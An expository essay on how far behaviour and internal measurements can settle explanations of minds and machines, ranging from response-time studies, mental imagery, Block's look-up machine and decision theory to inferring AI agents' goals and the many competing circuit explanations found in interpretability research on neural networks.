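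The method assumes *selective influence*, meaning that slowing one comparison doesn't change how long the other takes. Townsend's shared-capacity process violates this assumption. Suppose a fast and a slow comparison start together, each at half speed. The fast one finishes after 80 milliseconds, when the slow one has had the equivalent of 40 milliseconds at full speed. The slow one then gets the full capacity, needs another 60 milliseconds, and finishes at 140. Doing the comparisons one after the other would take the same total time, and the totals also match in the other three rows of the table. The full capacity is in use until both comparisons are done, so the order of the work doesn't affect when it ends.

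Results that fit the simultaneous pattern are therefore good evidence against a one-at-a-time search, provided that each manipulation affected only its own comparison. Results that fit the one-at-a-time pattern rule out independent simultaneous comparisons, but not simultaneous comparisons that share a fixed capacity.

One way to try to separate the remaining candidates is to interrupt people and examine their mistakes. A one-at-a-time search should leave at most one item partly processed, while a simultaneous search can leave several, and people's second guesses may reveal how many. When Townsend and a colleague tried this in a pilot experiment, the data passed their most lenient test for one-at-a-time processing but did less well on the stricter ones. The method can't distinguish simultaneous processing from rapid switching between items, which also leaves several partly processed.

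Another method is to show several items that each justify a "yes", so that people can respond once they have recognised any one of them. If people process the items simultaneously and with unlimited capacity, they should respond faster when there are more items. If they process items one at a time, the number should make no difference. It should also make no difference if *n* items share a fixed capacity, since the first still finishes at a rate of *n* × λ/*n* = λ. White (2026) compares models of all these kinds on their predictions for errors as well as response times, which gives more ways for the predictions to differ.

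Townsend thinks such experiments can answer the question in particular settings, but doubts that the answer will be the same for every task. Psychologists often find that a small change in the circumstances changes the result.

### Mental images and Anderson's mimicry argument

Response times were also central to a dispute about mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether the two shapes were the same. For matching shapes, the time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the two, by about a second for every 60 degrees. People seemed to be rotating one shape in their minds at a steady speed. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues later had people memorise a map of an island and imagine moving from one landmark to another, which took longer when the landmarks were farther apart.

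Kosslyn thought that mental images represent space roughly as pictures do, with nearby parts of the image standing for nearby parts of the scene. Zenon Pylyshyn thought they consist of descriptions, such as "the hut is north of the lake", in some internal code.

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A theory of imagery has to specify both a kind of representation and the processes that operate on it, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Suppose that, on one theory, people turn what they see into a picture P and then apply a process R that rotates it. Let *f* be a code that gives each picture its own description, so that *f*⁻¹ turns the description back into the picture. On the rival theory, people store *f*(P) and apply the process *f* R *f*⁻¹, which decodes the description, rotates the picture and encodes the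 result. The final description is *f*(R(P)), so people would give the same answers on either theory. This is essentially the change of coordinates that leaves a linear system's outputs the same.

The rival need not contain a picture at any stage, because there may be a direct way to calculate *f* R *f*⁻¹. If the description is a list of coordinates, for example, a quarter turn anticlockwise replaces each pair (x, y) with (−y, x). To match the response times as well, the rival could rotate the coordinates one degree at a time.

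Anderson's argument works only if the two kinds of representation preserve the same distinctions. If the description recorded only that the hut is north of the lake, no process could recover how far apart they are. If both preserve the same distinctions, he thought only other considerations, such as physiological evidence, could favour one theory over the other.

In replies published in 1979, Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth objected that a process isn't a serious competitor just because it can mimic another. It may be much more complex than the original, too slow if it has to translate at every step, or unmotivated. For example, nothing about lists of coordinates suggests that a half turn should take longer than a quarter turn, since the formula for a half turn, (−x, −y), is just as short. The rival process rotates the coordinates one degree at a time only because its inventor already knew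 the results.

Slowness is the weakest of these objections, because the mimic's steps could each be faster, and we can't infer the speed of a single step from response times alone. Lack of motivation is a better objection. Suppose that, before the experiment, times that rise steadily with the angle had a probability of 90% under the picture theory and 30% under the description theory, which allows many kinds of process. The result then triples the odds of the picture theory relative to the description theory. Anyone who now adopts the one-degree version of the description theory can match the picture theory's predictions, but has to start from that version's prior probability, which was only a small part of the description theory's. Anderson was right that further trials of the same kind can't separate the picture theory from its mimic, but it doesn't follow that the two are equally probable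 given the evidence.

Pylyshyn's explanation of the map results was simpler than Anderson's mimic. People know that it takes longer to travel farther, and when an experimenter asks them to imagine moving across a map, they may reproduce the delay. If so, the delay should disappear when the task doesn't involve imagining movement. Pylyshyn reported that it did when people only had to judge the direction of one landmark from another. But Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker found that people took longer to judge whether an arrow pointed at a remembered dot when the dot was farther away, although nobody had asked them to imagine movement. These experiments didn't end the dispute, but they tested the two theories in the forms people actually held.

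### What brain measurements have added

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, contains a distorted map of what the eyes see, in which neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring patches. In 1995 Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people as they imagined objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Imagining larger objects activated parts of the map that seeing larger objects would activate. In a 1999 experiment, magnetic pulses that disrupted this part of the brain slowed people down when they compared patterns of stripes, whether the patterns were remembered or visible.

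Pylyshyn replied that activity can have the layout of a picture without later processes using that layout. He also pointed out that people can rotate shapes in depth, while the map in the cortex is flat. Other evidence suggests that the map isn't essential. Some people with severe damage to the primary visual cortex still report vivid images, and some who say they have no mental images can do mental-rotation tasks.

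Recordings from single neurons come closer to following a process step by step. In 1989 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a monkey to push a handle in a direction 90 degrees anticlockwise from a light. Each neuron they recorded in the motor cortex was most active for movements in a particular direction, so they could combine the neurons' activity into an overall direction. In the fraction of a second before the monkey moved, this direction rotated from the light towards the correct movement through the angles in between. Paul Cisek and Stephen Scott later showed that the combined direction could also appear to rotate if activity for the first direction fades while activity for the second grows. To tell the two processes apart, we have to look at the individual neurons instead of their combined direction.

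Theories that predict the same behaviour can therefore still predict different brain measurements, as Anderson expected. These measurements are strong evidence that imagining and seeing share some mechanisms. But they help show whether mental images are like pictures or descriptions only with further assumptions about which activity represents what and which parts of the brain use it.

### Block's machine

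A psychologist who compares theories of memory search assumes that the participants are thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block asked whether behaviour could establish that something is thinking at all. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that we judge whether a machine can think by whether it can pass for a human in a typed conversation. Block described a machine that would pass this test but, in his view, have no intelligence.

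Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. Typing speed limits how much anyone can say in that time, so there are finitely many possible conversations. Imagine that programmers with unlimited time write down a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the judge might say next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine stores the complete list. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the next reply. If the judge asks for the sum of 17 and 25, it prints "42" without adding anything.

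During the hour, the machine is behaviourally equivalent to an intelligent person who would give the same replies, but the only intelligence behind its replies is the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how responses are produced, as well as on the capacity to respond sensibly. Anyone who calls the machine intelligent because no judge could tell it from a person would also have to call a very long book with a good index intelligent.

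A common objection is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge always has at least 1,000 possible remarks to choose from. After 20 remarks there are at least 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. After 27, there are more possible conversations than atoms in the observable universe. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that passing a Turing test can be good evidence of intelligence because a machine of feasible size could not store all the replies, just as a small program could not store every sum of two ten-digit numbers.

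Block anticipated the point about size and replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because it concerns what intelligence is. That is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour. It doesn't help a sceptic who wants to know whether something that talks sensibly is thinking, because if the thing fits in a room, we can rule out the complete list without looking inside it.

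We can't rule out every other kind of program that Block might have considered unintelligent. A program of feasible size could combine a large stock of ready-made replies with rules for adapting them. We would still have to find out how much of a given reply the program had computed rather than retrieved.

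## Inferring beliefs and goals from choices

Someone who carries an umbrella under a clear sky probably expects rain and wants to stay dry. But they might be sure it won't rain and want to look cautious. People's choices depend on both their beliefs and their desires, so a single choice fits many combinations of the two. Decision theorists have worked out how much more we can learn from many choices.

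### Reading probabilities from preferences

In expected utility theory, a person has a probability for each state of the world, such as rain or dry weather, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much they value it. To evaluate an option, we multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results. The person prefers the option with the highest total.

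In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences. Suppose someone would rather win £10 if it rains than win £10 if a fair coin lands heads. We infer that they think rain is more than 50% likely. If we replace the coin with an urn of 100 balls and vary how many are red, we can find their probability of rain to the nearest percent. We can then use gambles to measure utilities. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday and a 40% chance of a car gives the holiday 40% of the car's utility, if winning nothing counts as zero.

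Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities will reproduce them in this way. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

### Two people who make the same choices

Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same to a person in every state. Suppose Anna thinks rain is 50% likely and values money equally whatever the weather. Ben thinks rain is only 25% likely, but he sells ice cream and earns little on wet days, so extra money matters more to him then. He values every outcome in rain twice as much as Anna does, and every outcome in dry weather two-thirds as much.

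We offer them a choice of two vouchers. The rain voucher is worth 12 units of utility to Anna if it rains and nothing otherwise. The all-weather voucher is worth 5 units to her either way.

| | Rain voucher | All-weather voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 |
| Ben | 0.25 × 24 = 6 | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3⅓ = 5 |

Both choose the rain voucher. They will also agree on every other choice of this kind, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × ⅔ both equal 0.5. Using Savage's method, we would wrongly conclude that Ben thinks rain is 50% likely.

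The philosopher Edward Elliott describes the general method in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. A person's choices fix only the product of probability and utility in each state. We can therefore replace the person's probability *p* for a state with almost any other probability *q*, as long as we multiply the utility of every outcome in that state by *p*/*q*. For Ben, these factors are 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/0.75 = ⅔.

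We can't tell Anna and Ben apart by watching them learn, either. Suppose they both see a barometer reading that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' theorem, Anna's odds on rain go from 1:1 to 3:1, and Ben's go from 1:3 to 1:1. But Ben weighs outcomes in rain three times as heavily as outcomes in dry weather, so he still chooses as Anna does.

The economist Robert Aumann put a similar problem to Savage in a 1971 letter. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because the prize would mean nothing to him if she died. Treating "£10 as a widower" and "£10 with a living wife" as different prizes would describe the outcomes more fully, but Savage's method needs preferences about every outcome in every state, and nobody can be a widower in the state where his wife survives.

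The simplest way to distinguish Ben from Anna is to ask them how likely rain is. We could also check Ben's accounts to see whether he is short of money on wet days. Both methods give good evidence, but that evidence doesn't come from choices between bets.

### Whether degrees of belief are real

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, used another kind of alternative to question whether preferences reveal real inner states. In his example, we multiply each of Anna's probabilities by 9 and add 1, which gives a scale from 1 to 10. Rain and dry weather each get 5.5, but "rain or dry weather" gets 10 instead of 11, so the new numbers break the rule that the probabilities of incompatible possibilities add up. To evaluate an option, we multiply each utility *u* by the new number and then subtract *u*:

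(9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*

Every option's total is nine times what it was before, so the ranking stays the same. Anna's preferences therefore fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability just as well as ones that obey them. So it seems her preferences can't show that she has inner states with the structure of probabilities.

A realist could say that only the features common to all these representations are real. Zynda argued that this would leave little more than a ranking of possibilities from less to more likely. According to Elliott, Zynda combined this position with the view that attributing probabilities and utilities is essentially a way to interpret someone's preferences.

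Elliott replies that Zynda's scale describes the same beliefs in a different notation. When we lay two rods end to end, we usually add their lengths, but we could represent a length of *m* metres by 10^*m* and multiply instead. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would get the numbers 100 and 1,000, and the two together would get 100,000. This notation gives us no reason to deny that lengths add up. On Elliott's account, two representations describe the same psychology only if we can translate one into the other by applying one rule to all the probabilities and one rule to all the utilities.

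Ben fails this test. Anna gives rain and dry weather the same probability, so any such rule would give them the same new number, but Ben gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

I find this a convincing answer to Zynda's example, but Ben is still a problem for the realist, who has to say that there is a fact about whether someone is like Anna or like Ben even though no choice between bets would reveal it. That is reasonable if choices are evidence of beliefs and not what beliefs consist of. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue on other grounds that we cannot learn from theorems like Savage's what degrees of belief and utilities are.

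### Separating goals from planning

Expected utility theory assumes that people choose well by their own standards. If they sometimes make mistakes, we also have to infer how they get from their goals to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour doesn't determine this process. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them.

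Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the person would do in every situation. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so further observation would reveal nothing new. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner would turn that reward function into that policy.

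Suppose Carla always chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Here are four accounts of her:

- She wants chocolate and always picks what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid chocolate and always picks what she wants least.
- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.
- In each situation, all she wants is to do exactly what she does.

The first two accounts agree because reversing the sign of every reward makes the largest reward the smallest. A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* therefore always act alike. The same holds for imperfect planners. If −*p* is the planner that treats each goal as *p* would treat its opposite, then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*.

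We might hope to reject the strange accounts because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity much as Solomonoff did, by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. A program that describes a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with one more short step, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no account of Carla can be much simpler than her policy.
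2. Given a program for her policy, a few extra lines are enough to describe a person who wants nothing, or one who wants only to do what she does. These empty accounts are therefore almost as simple as any account can be.
3. Reversing both signs takes very little code, so an account and its opposite are about equally simple.

Small differences in length could still matter, but they depend on the programming language. A language with a shorter command for minimising than for maximising could reverse them.

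Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the empty accounts. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A policy specifies what each person would pay, but a sensible account must also specify how much of that amount was a mistake. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, and even from one occasion to the next.

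Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that to infer people's goals from their behaviour, we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Since people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, they must share some assumptions of this kind.

I think the case of opposite goals is less troubling than it looks. An engineer can tell a program to maximise profit or to minimise losses, where a profit counts as a negative loss, and nobody would say the two versions have opposite goals. If rewards only guide choices, Elliott's point about notation seems to apply, and the first two accounts of Carla are the same. They differ in substance only if wanting chocolate involves something more, such as being pleased to get it. The empty accounts are harder to dismiss this way because they put all the information about Carla in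 a different place.

### Beliefs as patterns or as parts

Dennett thought there need not be a hidden fact about which account of someone's mind is correct. In his view, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing them to it. He called this method the *intentional stance*. Few people could trace a chess program's calculations, but anyone who knows chess can suppose that the program knows the rules and wants to win, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen.

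Dennett didn't think we can ascribe whatever beliefs we like. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics but had no concept of belief. They would foresee the exact movements the broker was about to make to phone in an order for shares, but not see that many other movements would have placed the same order, or that the broker would have made one of those if the phone had been broken. The pattern they missed is real, but it is a pattern in behaviour and doesn't require any particular mechanism.

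The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner language stored in the head, in a way that lets it guide reasoning and action. One objection is that a sentence is either stored or not, while beliefs come in degrees. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) answers that degrees of belief can depend on people's dispositions to form such sentences and to take attitudes towards them. This makes belief depend partly on what a person would do, which brings representationalism a little closer to Dennett's view.

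Realism and instrumentalism differ on whether Block's machine, which finds all its replies in a stored list, would have beliefs. If such a machine could exist, we could predict it very well by ascribing beliefs to it, but it would have no structures of the kind Fodor described.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses, which fits Dennett's view.

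Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. An observer lists combinations of thermostat state and room temperature that are within this range and always lead to other combinations on the list. If the heater is on, the observer takes the thermostat to "believe" that the temperature is one of those listed with "on". When the room changes and the thermostat responds, the new combination is also on the list, so the new "belief" is also true.

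The "beliefs" can be trivial. A device that never changes state may be a good regulator of a room that stays warm anyway. Its only "belief" will be that the room is somewhere in the right range. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies the interpretation, including the idea that the device has a goal. But whether the room stays within the range is a fact about the device and the room.

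### Whether acting like an agent requires being built like one

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might consist of a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. If so, we could infer from a system's success that it has these parts.

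A giant look-up table, which works like Block's machine but lists actions instead of replies, appears to be a counterexample because it doesn't model or search for anything. Garrabrant replied that filling in such a table may require something agent-like. A simple program could instead print every possible table, but then picking out a good one might require something agent-like. His full conjecture is therefore that there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

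This version is much easier to defend, but we learn less from it. If a system acts like an agent, the architecture may be in its designer rather than in the system.

Others have tried to exclude look-up tables by their size, as Shieber did with Block's machine. One proposal is to take only systems with a description below a certain length, run them in many different environments, and discard those that perform badly. The hope is to prove that the remaining systems become more agent-like as the tests get longer and the standard gets higher. The environments have to be varied, because a system that always keeps to the left-hand wall can solve any maze without loops. The proposal does not define "agent-like structure", so it is not yet a conjecture that anyone could prove.

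Even short, successful programs may not have separate parts for modelling and planning. For example, a program could repeatedly guess a few ways the world might be, adjust its plan slightly to suit the guesses that best fit its observations, then discard the guesses. It could end up with a good plan without storing a settled model of the world.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites a related proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well enough across a wide range of changes to that environment. The proof works by calculating the model from the agent's choices. The agent must therefore contain the information in the model, but it may not store it in a separate part that we could find and label.

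### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Bellot and colleagues also ask how well we can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its past behaviour. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it were guided by a causal model of the world.
- In the original environment, the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision.
- The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will have the highest expected utility.
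- Observers can see the utility that the agent is trying to maximise.

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B. A particular level of blood pressure is found in 40% of patients, all of whom would recover with B but only half with A. Now suppose the system has to treat patients taking a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level.

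We know how the treatments affect the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, but not what the system's model implies about the other 60%, because nobody has observed them with that blood pressure. The model might imply that all of them would recover with a given treatment, or that none would. Its predicted recovery rate is therefore between 40% and 100% for B, and between 20% and 80% for A. These ranges overlap, so we can't predict which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the past data, one with recovery rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, and the other with 80% for A and 40% for B.

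More relevant experience would help. If a fraction *f* of the original patients had that blood pressure, and the treatments worked on them as before, B's rate would be at least *f* and A's at most 1 − *f*/2, so B is certain to look better to the system when *f* is above two-thirds.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, not how, its past behaviour doesn't let us rule out any decision. The agent's beliefs about what would have happened otherwise are also hard to infer. In the example, the system's model could imply that B harms nobody, or that 20% of patients would have recovered with A but don't with B. By one common definition of fairness, an agent's behaviour can never show that it believes a decision is unfair.

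The limits that the data put on what the system might do depend heavily on the assumption about utility. If the system's real goal could be completely unrelated to the recovery rate, the data would put no limits on its behaviour. If the two are closely related, some limits remain, though they are wider. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximises a utility that we can observe, so Armstrong and Mindermann's strange accounts don't arise here.

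The two results also concern different kinds of underdetermination. The two models of the medical system are only data-equivalent, so we could distinguish them by giving the system patients who take the second drug and seeing which treatment it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann's accounts of Carla predict the same choices in every situation, so no such test could distinguish them.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

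In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. One measure they criticise comes from Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024). On this measure, a mouse in a maze is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by supposing it is trying to reach the cheese as well as possible.

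Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse searching hard for cheese looks no different from one wandering at random. It is also unclear how to specify the goal, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

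Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking for goals inside a system is no easier, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the networks contained no trace of their tasks. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem, and running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

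They conclude that when we measure goal-directedness, we learn about the relation between a system and the framework we use to describe it. That seems correct, but a relation can still be objective. Once we specify a goal and a set of mazes, how well the goal predicts the mouse's movements doesn't depend on the observer.

We can also distinguish many possible goals by intervening. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a large meal, it was probably hungry earlier. If it runs just as eagerly to a lump of yellow wax, it may have been looking for something yellow. We can't separate goals this way if they would lead to different behaviour only in situations we can't create, although the difference could matter if the mouse ever got into one.

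## Explaining neural networks whose insides can be read

Anyone with a copy of a trained neural network can read every weight and every neuron's output, change any of them and run the network again, so they don't need to infer its structure from its behaviour. Yet people who know every number in a network usually can't explain how it does its task. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain this by describing the network's calculations as a simpler algorithm that people can follow. If full access determined the explanation, researchers studying the same network should all arrive at the same one.

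### Circuits, mappings and swaps

An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network it runs. Some researchers start with the location by looking for a *circuit*, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour when they delete everything else. Then they look for a *mapping*, a rule that translates the neurons' outputs into steps of an algorithm. A mapping is consistent if translating and then carrying out the algorithm's next step gives the same result as letting the network take its next step and then translating.

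Other researchers begin with an algorithm and test whether the network runs it. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One algorithm for XOR calculates "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Suppose we think a particular neuron represents "both inputs are 1". We can test this by swapping values between runs:

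1. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, and save the neuron's output.
2. We run it on the inputs 1 and 1, but replace the neuron's output with the saved value.
3. In the algorithm, "at least one" is still true but "both" is now false. The network should therefore answer 1 instead of 0.

If every possible swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts, the mapping is perfect by this test.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

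Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each of these, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' outputs. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

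They also tried starting with the algorithm, testing two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network this deep could implement. Both formulas passed every swap test, and together they had 159 perfect mappings onto the network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The count of circuit interpretations is an underestimate, because Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

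Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, perhaps because they had fewer neurons to spare. The number fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Large language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might leave fewer explanations for each, but they also have far more neurons.

Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they listed those in its last few layers, which each had at most three neurons, and found 3,209 that worked. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 of them.

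### Which explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same purpose and the same form but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels therefore don't count as incompatible. For example, "the network computes XOR" is compatible with an account of the logic gates it uses, and both are compatible with a list of every multiplication it performs.

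However, some explanations that meet their definition of incompatibility can be true together. Suppose a neuron adds up the two inputs, so that its output is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If we treat only 2 as "on", it computes "both inputs are 1". Both descriptions are accurate, and "it adds the inputs" covers them. Choices like this also multiply across neurons. If six neurons each had three acceptable interpretations, chosen independently, there would be 729 combinations.

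Two circuits can also each be enough to compute XOR, just as either of two pillars may be enough to hold up a roof. The explanations conflict if we also claim that each circuit is *the* mechanism, or that nothing outside it matters. We can test these stronger claims by changing the neurons outside each circuit.

If two explanations of a readable network disagree about what some change to the network would do, we can make the change and see. No such test is possible for two theories that agree about every possible observation. If the two explanations agree about every possible change, they may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. But we can try every change only in very small networks. Even trying every on-off combination of just 100 neurons would take about 10³⁰ tests.

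### Circuits in language models

The same problem occurs in models trained for real use. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers usually describe a circuit in GPT-2 as a set of connections between its components, chosen from about 32,500. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for this task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each always ranked the right name above the other when the remaining connections contributed nothing, but the circuits shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

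Chen and colleagues had told the search to avoid overlap. Without that instruction, the circuits found by 20 searches from different starting points still shared only 20 connections, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one circuit. Chen and colleagues also proved that such circuits should be common under some assumptions about how networks represent information. Roughly, the network's answer depends on the sum of many small contributions, and many different subsets have nearly the same sum.

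Some of this variety comes from the choice of test. A circuit passed if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. When another search method had to find circuits that matched GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34% of their combined connections, compared with 6% when only the two names mattered. The stricter test ruled out many of the alternative circuits.

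Circuits with different connections may also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using words that were rare or common in the training data. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa, although the circuits had looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough on their own to produce at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference.

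Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found more serious disagreement by varying the analyst's choices, including how to search for a circuit, how to delete the other connections and how to score the result. All the options came from published software. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations on GPT-2's name task and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the required score. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement put the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common put it in the late layers.

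Many of these circuits were poor explanations. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored everything except the layer, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. But even the large circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time, tended to fail on different examples, so they can't all be descriptions of the same mechanism. The study covers one task in one small model, and an analyst who required circuits to match GPT-2 on each example could reject many of them.

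### What a successful intervention shows

When Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The chosen neurons clearly mattered, but this doesn't show that the model needed all 18, or that removing others couldn't have had the same effect.

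Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied these questions in three models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions like the riddle, which requires working out that the film's main character is Simba before naming his enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their outputs with the ones they produced when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases.

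Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, it may be easiest to find several explanations for an answer when the model could easily have given a different one.

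Another experiment shows how a causal test can mislead. A smaller model had to choose the right capital for a country. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no such effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' outputs with their values from questions about other countries made almost no difference, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model relied on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

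Deleting the rest of a network can also change how the remaining part works. Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits from four search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, a standard score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The scan took so many measurements that some were bound to match the photographs by chance, and the analysis hadn't allowed for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

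One common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property of a text from a network's internal values. In an experiment with BERT, an older language model, probes judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network can pass on information that was already in the words, so a probe's success doesn't show that training produced the information it reads. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

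This comparison takes little compute and is worth making. If a trained network does better than all 20 random copies, the result is significant at the usual 5% level. But that doesn't show that the explanation is the only one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose between them, and allowing only simpler explanations helps. In other cases the network has several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Simplicity may not help here. Suppose two neurons both copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. A circuit through either neuron reproduces the behaviour, and the two circuits are equally simple.

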